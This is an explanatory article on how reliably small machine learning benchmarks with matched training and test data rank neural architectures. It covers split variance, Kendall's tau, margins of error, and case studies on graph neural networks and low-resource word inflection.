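# Ranking neural architectures on small benchmarks with matching training and test data

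## What it means for a benchmark to rank architectures reliably

A machine learning benchmark is a shared dataset with an agreed way of scoring that researchers use to compare methods. When the methods are neural networks, researchers often compare their architectures, meaning the layers of each network and how they connect. They train each candidate on one part of the data, score it on another, and rank the candidates by score. The ranking matters because, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm rests largely on its beating the state of the art on a relevant benchmark.

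Many benchmarks are small, and researchers usually take the training and test items from one source. This makes comparisons easy to run and repeat, but it doesn't show whether the top-ranked architecture would stay on top if something about the experiment changed.

### From dataset to leaderboard

A standard comparison divides the dataset into training, validation and test items. Researchers fit the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to the training items. They use the validation items (called the development set in some fields) to make choices such as when to stop training, and the test items to compute the final score. Each such division is called a split. A random split assigns items by chance, so the training and test items follow nearly the same distribution. *Generalization*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, states the field's standard assumption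 that training and test data come independently from identical distributions.

Benchmark creators sometimes match the training and test data deliberately. MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, is based on data from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute's training data contained handwriting from 2,000 Census Bureau employees, and its test data contained handwriting from 500 high school students. The textbook chapter *Datasets* recounts that MNIST's creators mixed the two groups and split the mixture again. The institute's original test set was shifted, meaning that its distribution differed from that of the training data. A test set can be shifted by design or because someone collected it separately. An adversarial split is more extreme, because the researcher divides the data to make the test items as unlike the training items as possible.

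A leaderboard is a public list of methods ranked by test score. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept an informal one on a personal website, and a snapshot from February 1999 shows why such lists are hard to interpret. A simple network with 300 hidden units (the computing elements between input and output) got 4.7% of the test digits wrong, and one with 1,000 hidden units got 4.5% wrong. Training on distorted copies of the digits reduced the error to 3.6% for the smaller network and 3.8% for the larger one, reversing their order. Straightening slanted digits reduced the smaller network's error to 1.6%.

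The number of hidden units is part of the architecture, while distortion and straightening are part of the training recipe. The recipe is everything besides the architecture that affects the result: the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the stopping rule, augmentation (adding altered copies of training items) and pretraining on other data. For these two networks, the recipe changed the error rate by as much as three percentage points and the architecture changed it by 0.2 points. Architecture could also matter a great deal. LeNet-5, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, had an error rate of 0.95% without any distorted copies.

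Training every architecture with the same recipe can also be unfair. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) trained three convolutional networks and one transformer (a design that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another) to detect cancer in tissue images. All four used the convolutional networks' settings. The transformer's accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%, little better than chance, while the others ranged from 60% to 85%. Eve and colleagues interpreted this as a failure to learn under those settings rather than as evidence about transformers in general, and left the transformer out of their rankings.

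### Trained networks and the procedures behind them

A trained network is one set of weights. The same training procedure would have produced different weights with another seed, the number that fixes a random choice. One seed may fix the initial weights and the order of the training data, and another may fix how the data is split. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, call the set of weights a model and the procedure a learning approach, and they measured the effects of confusing the two.

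One study trained a single network design 100,000 times on each of seven language-labelling tasks, changing only the random seed, and split the results into two groups as if they came from different designs. A significance test with the usual 5% threshold should find a difference in at most 5% of comparisons. On CoNLL 2003, a dataset for finding names in English text, it found one in 31% of comparisons between single runs. Choosing the best of 50 runs on the validation data before each comparison only lowered the figure to 22%. The test is valid for comparing two sets of trained weights, but its result does not justify concluding that one design is better than another.

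Research on architectures needs a ranking of procedures, and that means a ranking of averages. Eve and colleagues define the quantity to estimate as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

R(F, n) = average, over D and s, of the error of F(D, s)

Here F is the learning procedure, D is a training set of n items, and s is the random choices made in training. F(D, s) is the resulting network. Its error is defined over the whole population of possible items, so a test set can only estimate it. Tuning counts as part of F if it uses only the training data. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) also includes hyperparameter search in the procedure, and treats any measured score as one draw of a random variable. Across the paper's five tasks, resampling the data changed the score most. The variance due to initial weights was generally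 less than half as large, so a researcher who reruns training on a fixed split with new seeds for the weights measures only part of the uncertainty.

Even when a benchmark correctly ranks architectures by mean accuracy, the top-ranked one may not be the one that usually wins. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 Yelp reviews. BERT had slightly higher mean accuracy, but XLM-RoBERTa was more accurate in roughly 70% to 85% of comparisons on a single split. XLM-RoBERTa occasionally failed badly in training, which lowered its mean. Someone who can detect and restart failed runs might reasonably prefer it.

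### Four things "reliable" can mean

An order of architectures can survive some changes to the experiment and not others. Four changes matter here.

| What changes | What the researcher does | What a reversal would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The test items | Scores the same trained networks on fresh items from the same source | The old items happened to favour one network |
| The seeds or the split | Trains again with new seeds, or on a new split of the same dataset | Luck in training or in the division decided the order |
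| The training-set size | Trains again with more or fewer items | The better design depends on how much data there is |
| The distribution | Scores the networks on a shifted test set | The better design depends on what kind of data it meets |

If the order reverses on fresh items or after retraining, the original experiment probably ranked the architectures incorrectly even for its own setting. A reversal at another training-set size is weaker evidence of an error. R(F, n) is defined for a particular size n, so one design can truly be best at 1,000 items and second at 100,000. Eve and colleagues therefore ranked their networks separately at each size. Similarly, an order that reverses on shifted data may still have been right on the original distribution. These last two kinds of reversal matter when people use a small benchmark as evidence about larger or different data, as they often do.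 The cases below return to these four questions, which can overlap in practice because a new split replaces training items as well as test items.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of architectures and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If they do, the pair is concordant; if they disagree, it is discordant. Then

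tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings fully agree, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For example, if one experiment ranks four architectures A, B, C, D and a repeat ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree on B and C. Tau is then (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

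With only four architectures, that is weak evidence of agreement. Of the 24 possible orders, four give a tau of at least 0.67 with any given order, so two unrelated rankings have a one in six chance of agreeing this well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives a similar warning about Spearman's correlation, another measure of rank agreement, from a study that ranked four variants under three training seeds. So few values are possible there that a negative average means only that no consistent order showed up, not that the rankings oppose one another.

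*RECOB* (2026), a benchmark for methods that plan experiments in chemistry and materials science, scores ten such methods against trained models that stand in for the laboratory. Rank correlation is more informative with ten methods, which make 45 pairs. When the benchmark's developers retrained the stand-in models with three different seeds, Kendall's tau between each pair of the resulting rankings was 0.911, 0.911 and 1.000. A tau of 0.911 means that two rankings ordered two of the 45 pairs differently. The same three methods filled the top three places each time.

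Tau gives every pair equal weight. A swap lowers it by the same amount whether it occurs at the top or bottom of the list, and whether the two designs are nearly equal or far apart in quality. Someone who wants to know the winner should therefore look at the top places directly, while someone who only wants to discard poor designs can tolerate many swaps. Klüttermann et al. (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, studied algorithms for finding unusual items in data. Most of the algorithms came first under at least some benchmark settings, and the average ranks of seven of them ranged only from 3.37 to 4.88. But choosing favorable settings could not easily make a consistently poor algorithm look good. Such a benchmark can be used to rule out weak methods even if it doesn't identify the best one.

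### Three things called overfitting

In the textbook sense, a network overfits when it fits its training data more closely than the underlying distribution. It has learned details peculiar to the training items that don't help on new ones. A matched test set exposes this well because the network scores high on the training items and clearly lower on the test items.

People also use "overfitting" for what happens when researchers repeatedly choose designs by their scores on the same test set. Test-set reuse can fit the designs to the quirks of those particular items even though no network trains on them. Suppose twenty architectures all have a true accuracy of 80% and make their mistakes independently. On a test set of 100 items, the best of the twenty will score about 87% on average, through luck alone. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the problem with a cartoon in which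 someone tests so many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne that one passes by chance. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for this effect, which they call adaptive overfitting, in over a hundred Kaggle competitions.

Detecting score inflation from test set reuse requires fresh or hidden items, because the inflated scores were measured on the reused set. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix ran a public contest to predict film ratings. It kept about three million ratings secret, computed the running leaderboard on half of them and chose the winner on the other half. Entrants made 44,014 submissions but got no leaderboard feedback on the ratings that decided the prize. Reuse may also inflate all scores by similar amounts and leave their order unchanged. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging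 science of machine learning benchmarks*, rankings replicate from one dataset to another far better than absolute scores do.

The remaining kind of "overfitting" comes from train-test overlap, where test items share parts with training items or nearly duplicate them, so a network can succeed by remembering. TIMIT, a speech dataset, has ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. If someone shuffled all 6,300 recordings and held back a fifth for testing, about nine speakers in ten would appear in both sets, and a network could score higher by having learned their voices. Reshuffling would produce a test set with the same flaw that favoured the same networks, so the ranking could look stable across splits and still be wrong about new speakers. Overlap changes a ranking only if some architectures exploit it more than others, and a matched test score can't show whether they do.

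### The margin of error on one accuracy

Even without any of these problems, a test accuracy is an estimate from a finite number of items. If a network is right on a proportion p of all possible items, and the test set has n independent items, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. At 80% accuracy with 100 test items, the standard error is 4 points and the margin about 7.8 points either way. With 1,000 items the margin is about 2.5 points, and with 10,000 about 0.8. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. On MNIST's usual test set of 10,000 images, an error rate of 4.5% has a margin of about 0.4 points, so the gaps of 0.2 points between the smaller and the larger network in 1999 are no basis for ranking them.

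The formula matched reasonably well with the spread of scores that Bouthillier and colleagues got by resampling the data in three classification tasks. Its intervals are slightly too narrow on small test sets, though. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results for systems of known accuracy and found that, with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula does worst on a perfect score, where it gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still gives sensible results for scores at or near 0% and 100%. For 100 right answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 96% to 100%. For 80 out of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%, close to what the simple formula gives.

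Both formulas assume that the items are independent. A network tends to get several questions about the same passage right or wrong together, which makes the true margin wider than the one calculated from the item count. The margin also applies only to the score of one trained network and excludes random variation between training runs. The difference between two networks has a separate margin. A paired test, which compares the networks item by item, can often narrow it, as can repeated cross-validation, which averages over many splits.

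### How common small datasets are

Test sets of a few hundred items are common. In November 2026, Eve and colleagues examined the most used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, and found that more than half had fewer than 1,000 items. They also list small datasets that researchers use heavily in particular fields, including the following, with citation counts from the same month.

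| Dataset | Field | Items | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench | Medical language | 207 | 237 |
| CUAD | Legal contracts | 510 | 573 |
| MBPP | Code generation | 974 | 5,736 |
| PubMedQA (labelled part) | Medical language | 1,000 | 2,542 |
| SciFact | Fact-checking | 1,409 | 1,254 |
| Medical Segmentation Decathlon | Medical imaging | 30 to 750 in each of 10 tasks | 2,260 |

These are the sizes before any split. Holding back a fifth of 1,000 items leaves 200 for testing, which gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points at 80% accuracy. Researchers have long used datasets this small. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which helped to spread the use of separate training and test sets from the late 1980s, consists mostly of datasets with a few hundred or a few thousand items. Its most popular dataset describes 150 iris flowers.

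Larger datasets are available to researchers who select for size. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), which compares automated machine learning tools, uses 513 OpenML datasets from curated suites, ranging from 240 to 100,000 rows with a median of 27,901. Testing on a fifth of a median-sized dataset would reduce the margin of error at 80% accuracy to about one percentage point.

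## Citation graphs: how a new split changes the winner

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Each paper has attributes, usually a record of which words it contains, and belongs to one subject class. In node classification, a researcher gives a network the classes of a few papers and has it predict the classes of the rest. The network trains on the words and citations of every paper, including the test papers, but not on the classes it must predict.

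A graph neural network represents each node as a list of numbers. Each layer updates that list by combining it with the neighbours' lists, so after two layers the prediction for a paper depends on papers up to two citations away. Architectures differ mainly in how they combine neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), takes a weighted average in which the weights depend only on how many links each node has. The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and MoNet learns its own averaging filters. GraphSAGE summarises the neighbours separately and joins the summary to the node's own numbers.

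### A split that many papers shared

For years, most papers on these architectures used the same three citation graphs and the same split of each, with 20 labelled papers per class for training.

| Dataset | Papers | Classes | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 7 | 140 | 500 | 1,000 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 6 | 120 | 500 | 1,000 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 3 | 60 | 500 | 1,000 |

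Even researchers who repeated their experiments many times kept to this split. *Graph Random Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs* (2020), for example, averages 100 training runs with different seeds on each dataset but always uses the same 140 training papers for Cora.

In the first GCN paper, the network correctly classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers and 70.3% of CiteSeer's on the standard split, but averaged 80.1% and 67.9% over ten random splits of the same size. Kipf and Welling did not run rival methods on the random splits, so their experiment couldn't show whether changing the split also changed the ranking.

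### The same recipe on new splits

*Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) tested the ranking directly by comparing GCN, GAT, MoNet and three versions of GraphSAGE with four simpler baselines. The original papers had used very different training procedures, with at most 200 passes through the training data for GCN, at most 100,000 for GAT and ten for GraphSAGE. When a new design won, it was therefore unclear whether the improvement came from the architecture or the training procedure.

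Shchur and colleagues gave every graph network the same optimiser, stopping rule and hyperparameter search, and capped the number of weights. They chose each network's settings by its average accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer, then kept those settings for all eight datasets. The other six were PubMed, a larger version of Cora, two graphs of scientific co-authors and two of products that Amazon customers buy together. For each dataset they drew 100 random splits and trained every network from 20 random initialisations on each split, for a total of 2,000 runs per network and dataset.

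In a smaller experiment, they ran four of the networks on the standard split and on one other random split of the same size. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Network | Cora, standard | Cora, second | CiteSeer, standard | CiteSeer, second | PubMed, standard | PubMed, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
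| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| GraphSAGE (max-pool) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The winner changed on all three datasets. On CiteSeer, the standard split gives the order GAT, MoNet, GCN, GraphSAGE, and the second split gives GCN, GAT, MoNet, GraphSAGE. Four of the six pairs are concordant: GAT stays ahead of MoNet, and all three stay ahead of GraphSAGE. The other two are discordant, because GCN overtakes both GAT and MoNet. Kendall's tau is therefore

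(4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33

Two unrelated orders of four networks would agree at least this well in 9 of 24 cases. If a tie counts as neither concordant nor discordant, tau is 0.17 on Cora and −0.17 on PubMed.

Shchur and colleagues call the new ranking "completely different". That is fair for PubMed but too strong for the other two datasets, where the leaders changed order but GraphSAGE came last on both splits by at least 2.5 points.

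Changing the split also moved the scores much more than retraining did. GAT's accuracy on Cora fell by 4.9 points, while its standard deviation on either split was under one point. Because the training papers changed too, this comparison can't separate chance differences between splits from the effects of test-set reuse. The second split is also only one draw. Over all 100 random splits, GAT's mean accuracy on Cora was slightly higher than GCN's (81.8% against 81.5%), as it was on the standard split but not on the second.

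### What held up over a hundred splits

Two of the baselines used only the attributes, and two used only the links, by spreading known labels from each node to its neighbours. Among the ten methods, the graph networks had average ranks between 2.3 and 6.4, where 1 is best, and the baselines had average ranks between 7.4 and 8.8. On Cora, the best baseline reached 74.4%, about seven points below GCN. Baselines sometimes beat a graph network on a single dataset. On the larger Cora, for example, a links-only baseline reached 51.0%, while the max-pool version of GraphSAGE reached only 40.7%.

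This is good evidence for using words and links together, but weaker evidence for using neural networks, because each baseline had only the words or only the links. In *Graph as a Feature*, Delarue, Bonald and Viard (2024) gave a logistic regression both kinds of information by adding each node's list of neighbours to its attributes. They report that it outperformed GCN and more complex graph networks across varied datasets.

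The hundred splits separated the leading designs much less clearly. On Cora, GCN, GAT and MoNet had mean accuracies between 81.3% and 81.8%, each with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across splits and initialisations. If single scores varied independently and normally by that much, GAT would beat GCN only about 56% of the time. The averages are far more precise than any single score, so the small difference between them may be real, but a researcher with one split would have little chance of detecting it.

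### Why the simplest design had the best average rank

GCN had the best average rank, 2.3, followed by MoNet and the mean version of GraphSAGE at 2.7 and GAT at 3.6. GCN had the highest mean accuracy on only two of the eight datasets, while the mean version of GraphSAGE had the highest on three. GCN still had the better average rank because it never placed below third.

Shchur and colleagues think the reason is probably that all the models were tuned equally, and they cite similar results from researchers who retuned older language models. GCN's advantage did not come from having fewer weights, since GCN, GAT and MoNet each had about 92,000. Twenty labelled nodes per class may be too few to learn much about which neighbours matter, in which case GCN loses little by not learning this. The study did not test that explanation.

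Failed runs explain part of GAT's poor rank. On one Amazon dataset, 138 of its 2,000 runs ended with accuracy below 40%, although its median was close to that of the other graph networks. The ranking used the average of the 20 initialisations on each split. A single run at 40% instead of 91% lowers that average by about 2.5 points, which is more than the differences between the leading networks on that dataset. As with XLM-RoBERTa on the Yelp reviews, someone who restarts failed runs might rank the designs differently. GAT also trailed GCN by ten points on the larger Cora graph, which has 67 classes. The settings, chosen on two graphs with six and seven classes, may have suited GAT badly there.

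### Significance tests and retuned baselines

More recent work has added proper significance tests, though not always new splits. In *GRAPHNETZ*, da Costa and Modenesi (2026) present a framework that reports paired tests by default, comparing two architectures seed by seed. They trained GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and a graph transformer with ten training seeds on the standard splits of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. Ten of the 18 pairwise differences were significant. GCN beat GAT on all three datasets.

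Yet Shchur and colleagues had found GAT ahead of GCN on the standard splits of Cora and CiteSeer. Da Costa and Modenesi used the same splits, but with fixed hyperparameters and a fixed number of training passes. Their significant results show only that the order would probably hold for new training seeds with the same settings and splits.

They also compared the four architectures on ten varied tasks, including classifying molecules and predicting missing links. The average ranks ran from 2.10 for GraphSAGE to 2.90 for GAT, so no two architectures differed by the 1.48 needed for significance. This doesn't mean that they are equally good. They differed a great deal on some tasks, but different ones won. On a graph of internet connections, for example, GCN scored 0.967 and GAT 0.652, where guessing gives 0.5. The significance threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number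 of tasks, so the 0.80 gap between GraphSAGE and GAT would need about 35 tasks to become significant.

Tuning can also erase apparent progress. *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (Luo, Shi and Wu, 2024) compares GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE with newer graph transformers after retuning all of them. In the published figures for Cora, a transformer called SGFormer led GCN by 84.5% to 81.6%. After retuning, GCN led by 85.1% to 84.8%. The paper reports that the top model was one of the three older designs on 17 of 18 datasets, but some of these wins, including the one on Cora, are smaller than the spread between runs. The results are better evidence that the transformers' lead came mostly from a gap in tuning than that GCN now ranks first.

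Some of what Luo and colleagues call tuning changed the architecture. Their search included the number of layers and whether to use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. On Roman-Empire, a graph of the words in a Wikipedia article, GCN reached 91.3% with residual connections and 74.8% without them.

Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such problems are common in graph learning, and they criticise small datasets, inconsistent splits and outdated baselines. As an example, they retuned an older network called GINE and enlarged it from 3.8 million to 22.7 million weights. This cut its error on a large molecular dataset by more than 20%, bringing it close to the error of several transformers. Other papers routinely cite GINE's earlier published score on that dataset.

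They object to the datasets as well as the tuning. In nine comparisons on molecular datasets, they replaced the chemical bonds with a fixed pattern of links unrelated to the molecule, and in five of them the networks did as well or better. A dataset where this happens is a poor test of how well an architecture uses a graph. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general check of whether performance changes when a dataset's links or attributes are removed or scrambled.

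### Duplicate nodes in other small graphs

Cora and its companions are homophilous, meaning that linked nodes tend to share a class. Researchers who designed networks for heterophilous graphs, where linked nodes tend to differ in class, often tested them on two graphs of Wikipedia articles, Squirrel and Chameleon. The task is to predict how much traffic an article gets. In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found that more than half of the nodes in each graph were duplicates, with the same monthly traffic and outgoing links as another node. One group of duplicates in Chameleon had 92 nodes. Random splits put members of the same group in both training and test sets, so a network could find the answer for a test node by matching its links to those of a training node.

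Platonov and colleagues ran 17 models with and without the duplicates. FSGNN, a network designed for such graphs, ranked first on both original datasets. Without duplicates it fell to tenth on Squirrel and fourth on Chameleon. Another specialised network, GloGNN, fell from third on Chameleon to last. Kendall's tau between the original and filtered rankings, calculated from the ranks they list, is 0.16 for Squirrel and 0.15 for Chameleon. Some of the reshuffling is probably noise, because filtering left only 890 nodes in Chameleon and the standard deviations there were mostly three or four points. But the drops in accuracy also varied widely, from about six to 44 points on Chameleon, which suggests that some architectures benefited much more than others from the train-test overlap. More random splits of the original data would not have revealed these differences.

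The flawed versions remain in use. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) uses the original Squirrel and Chameleon in its main comparison and reports results on the filtered versions in an appendix.

Platonov and colleagues also built five new datasets, including Roman-Empire, and found that standard graph networks took 13 of the 15 top-three places. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues objected that those standard networks had layers the original designs lacked. When they removed these layers, GCN's accuracy on Roman-Empire fell from 73.7% to 44.4%, below all eight specialised networks in the original comparison. They kept the old hyperparameters, so the lower figure may understate what plain GCN can achieve. Even so, the result undermines the claim that the standard designs, as first published, beat the specialised ones.

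### Whether larger graphs changed the order

*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* (2020) rejects Cora and CiteSeer as benchmarks because nearly all graph networks perform about equally well on them. *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) introduced much larger graphs with test sets that deliberately differ from the training data. On the citation graph, researchers train on papers published up to 2017 and test on those from 2019 onwards. On the product graph, they train on the best-selling products and test on the rest, and on the protein graph they test on species absent from the training data.

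Luo and colleagues' results after retuning include three of these graphs and Pokec, a large social network. The scores are accuracies in percent, except on the protein graph, where they measure how reliably a neural network ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Graph | Nodes | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, for comparison | 2,708 | 85.1 | 84.5 | 83.9 |
| Computer science papers | 169,343 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
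| Pokec | 1,632,803 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| Amazon products | 2,449,029 | 82.3 | 81.0 | 83.9 |
| Proteins | 132,534 | 77.3 | 85.0 | 82.2 |

The three designs rank in the same order on the other citation graph and on Pokec as they do on Cora, with gaps of about half a point or less. GraphSAGE wins on the product graph, and GCN comes last by almost five points on the protein graph. The larger graphs can separate the designs more clearly, but no design wins on all of them.

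It is hard to say how much of the change comes from dataset size, the shifted test sets or the kind of data. When Hu and colleagues used random splits instead, GraphSAGE's accuracy on the product graph rose from 78.5% to 88.2%. But they ran only one network per dataset this way, so we can't tell whether the shift changed the ranking. Tuning is also no less important on a large dataset. On the protein graph, GAT had the worst published score of the three designs, at 72.0, but the best after retuning, at 85.0.

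## Word inflection in low-resource languages: overlap between training and test items

Train-test overlap in word inflection is less obvious than the duplicate nodes in Squirrel and Chameleon. Each test item pairs a word with a set of grammatical features, and either can appear in the training data without the other.

In word inflection, a system produces an inflected form from a lemma (the dictionary form of a word) and features such as tense, person and number. Given "walk" and "verb, past", it should output "walked". A training item contains the lemma, the features and the inflected form. At test time the system gets only the lemma and the features, and its answer counts as correct only if every character is right. Such systems are most useful for low-resource languages, which have little annotated text, and for languages whose words take many forms.

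### The SIGMORPHON shared tasks

SIGMORPHON, a research group on computational morphology and phonology, has run inflection competitions since 2016. The organisers take their data from UniMorph, a database of inflection tables, and usually publish one split per language. The competitions grew from 10 languages in 2016 to 90 in 2020, when ten teams entered 22 systems. *SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0* (Vylomova, White and colleagues, 2020) lists four winners. Two were transformers trained on one language at a time, and two were recurrent networks, which read a word character by character, trained on many languages at once, so the winners differed in training recipe as well as architecture.

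*The CoNLL–SIGMORPHON 2018 Shared Task* (2018) ranks systems by average accuracy, but for each language it also marks the systems that a sign test could not distinguish from the best one. A sign test compares two systems on the test items that only one of them gets right. It accounts for chance in the choice of test items, but it can't show whether another split would have produced a different winner.

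### Four types of overlap

Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, sort test items into four types by which of their parts also occur in training. Suppose the training set has only two items: "see" with its present participle "seeing", and "sit" with its past tense "sat". Four test items then illustrate the types.

| Test item | Lemma in training? | Feature set in training? |
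|---|---|---|
| see, past | yes | yes |
| sit, infinitive | yes | no |
| eat, past | no | yes |
| run, third person singular present | no | no |

None of these four types of test item repeats a training item, so a random split can contain all of them without breaking the rule against testing on training data. But they test different abilities. "Eat, past" requires a system to apply a known category to a new word, while "sit, infinitive" requires it to work out a new category for a known word.

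Whether a new category is predictable depends on the language. In Turkish, each feature mostly has its own suffix. Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2022), in *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0*, explain that a student who has never seen a dative plural could still work out "guakamolelere" from some of the other forms of "guakamole". In English, someone who has never seen a past tense can't guess that it usually ends in "-ed".

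The same researchers re-examined the 2018 competition and found that the amount of overlap might explain some of its scores. With the smallest Turkish training set, 39.6% of the test items had a feature set that occurred in training, and the best system scored 39.5%. With the medium set, the figures were 94.1% and 90.7%. Azeri is closely related to Turkish and has very similar inflection, but with its smallest training set the figures were 71.0% and 65.0%. Azeri may have looked easier mainly because of how its data was split into training and test sets.

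### Six languages and three ways to draw a split

The 2023 study by Kodner and colleagues covers Arabic, English, German, Spanish, Swahili and Turkish. These languages are widely spoken, but the study used small training sets of 400 or 1,600 items (800 for the larger Swahili set), each with another 100 to 400 items for validation. The test sets had 1,000 items.

The study compared four systems. One was a character-level transformer. Two were versions of CLUZH, a neural transducer from the University of Zurich that converts the lemma into the inflected form character by character. The greedy version takes the most likely next step, while the beam version keeps the four best partial answers. Both versions share an architecture, so a difference between their results can't be attributed to network design. The fourth was a non-neural baseline, which collects changes such as "add -ed" from the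 training data and applies the most common suitable one.

Kodner and colleagues drew the splits in three ways. The last two columns give the average share of test items whose feature set occurred in training.

| Sampling | Method | 400 training items | 1,600 training items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every form is equally likely | 80% | 96% |
| Frequency-weighted | Common forms are more likely, especially in training | 90% | 95% |
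| Overlap-aware | At most half the test items may have a seen feature set | 49% | 50% |

Uniform sampling is closest to what most of the shared tasks had done. Overlap-aware sampling produces an adversarial split because it deliberately withholds some feature sets from training.

They drew each kind of split five times per language. The paper's "random seeds" fix these draws, not the initial weights of the networks. The results therefore show how much scores vary between splits, but they do not separately measure the effect of retraining on the same split, which an earlier study of dividing words into morphemes did measure.

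### How much the scores moved

Accuracy averaged 48.0 points higher on seen feature sets than on unseen ones with the small training sets, and 49.8 points higher with the large ones. Moving from the small to the large training sets raised overall accuracy by only 9.5 points.

The gap persisted even where unseen categories should have been predictable. With the larger training sets, it was 52 points in Turkish and 39 in Swahili, compared with 36 in German. Unpredictable test items therefore can't explain all of the low scores on unseen feature sets, although they probably explain much of the 80-point gap in English.

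Scores also varied between splits drawn in the same way. Under uniform sampling, the best and worst of a system's five scores in a language differed by an average of 4.5 points with small training sets and 4.0 with large ones. Under overlap-aware sampling, the average gaps were 12.1 and 13.1 points, respectively.

Chance variation in which items were selected for testing could account for most of the range in scores under uniform sampling. At 79% accuracy, a test set of 1,000 independent items has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and five such scores would typically span about three points. For overlap-aware splits, where accuracy averaged 61%, the same calculation gives a range of 3.6 points, much smaller than the observed 13.

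A likely reason is that the items in overlap-aware splits are not independent. If training omits a feature set, a system tends to get the test items with that feature set right or wrong together. The English data has only six feature sets, so a score can depend heavily on which of them a split withholds. Kodner and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but say it needs confirmation. Fixing the proportion of overlap made the test more informative about generalisation, but also made a single split even less adequate for ranking systems.

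### How one average hides different winners

With the larger training sets, the beam version of CLUZH averaged 78.32% and the transformer 78.07%. Despite these similar averages, the two systems scored quite differently on each kind of split. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| System | Uniform | Frequency-weighted | Overlap-aware | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUZH (beam) | 85.4 | 85.8 | 63.7 | 78.3 |
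| Transformer | 78.8 | 88.6 | 66.9 | 78.1 |
| Non-neural baseline | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 65.8 |

CLUZH led by 6.6 points under uniform sampling, and the transformer led by about three points under each of the other sampling methods, so their average scores were nearly equal. An evaluation that used only uniform splits, as most of the competitions did, would have shown a clear win for CLUZH.

The two systems also had different strengths within a single test set. On overlap-aware splits with small training sets, CLUZH scored 83.7% on seen feature sets and the transformer 78.1%. On unseen feature sets the transformer led by 36.0% to 32.2%. If p is the proportion of test items with seen feature sets, then

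overall accuracy = p × accuracy on seen feature sets + (1 − p) × accuracy on unseen feature sets

Here p was about 0.49, and CLUZH won narrowly. With the same two pairs of accuracies, the transformer would win if p were below about 0.40. Researchers who split their data at random don't choose p, and it can vary widely. It averaged 0.44 in Turkish and almost 1 in English under uniform sampling with small training sets.

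When p is close to 1, the overall score barely reflects accuracy on unseen categories. On the uniform and frequency-weighted splits, overall accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on seen feature sets and only 0.16 with accuracy on unseen ones. On the overlap-aware splits, the correlations were 0.45 for seen feature sets and 0.93 for unseen ones. An overlap-aware average therefore reflects accuracy on seen feature sets less well, which is why Kodner and colleagues recommend reporting each overlap type separately however the split is drawn.

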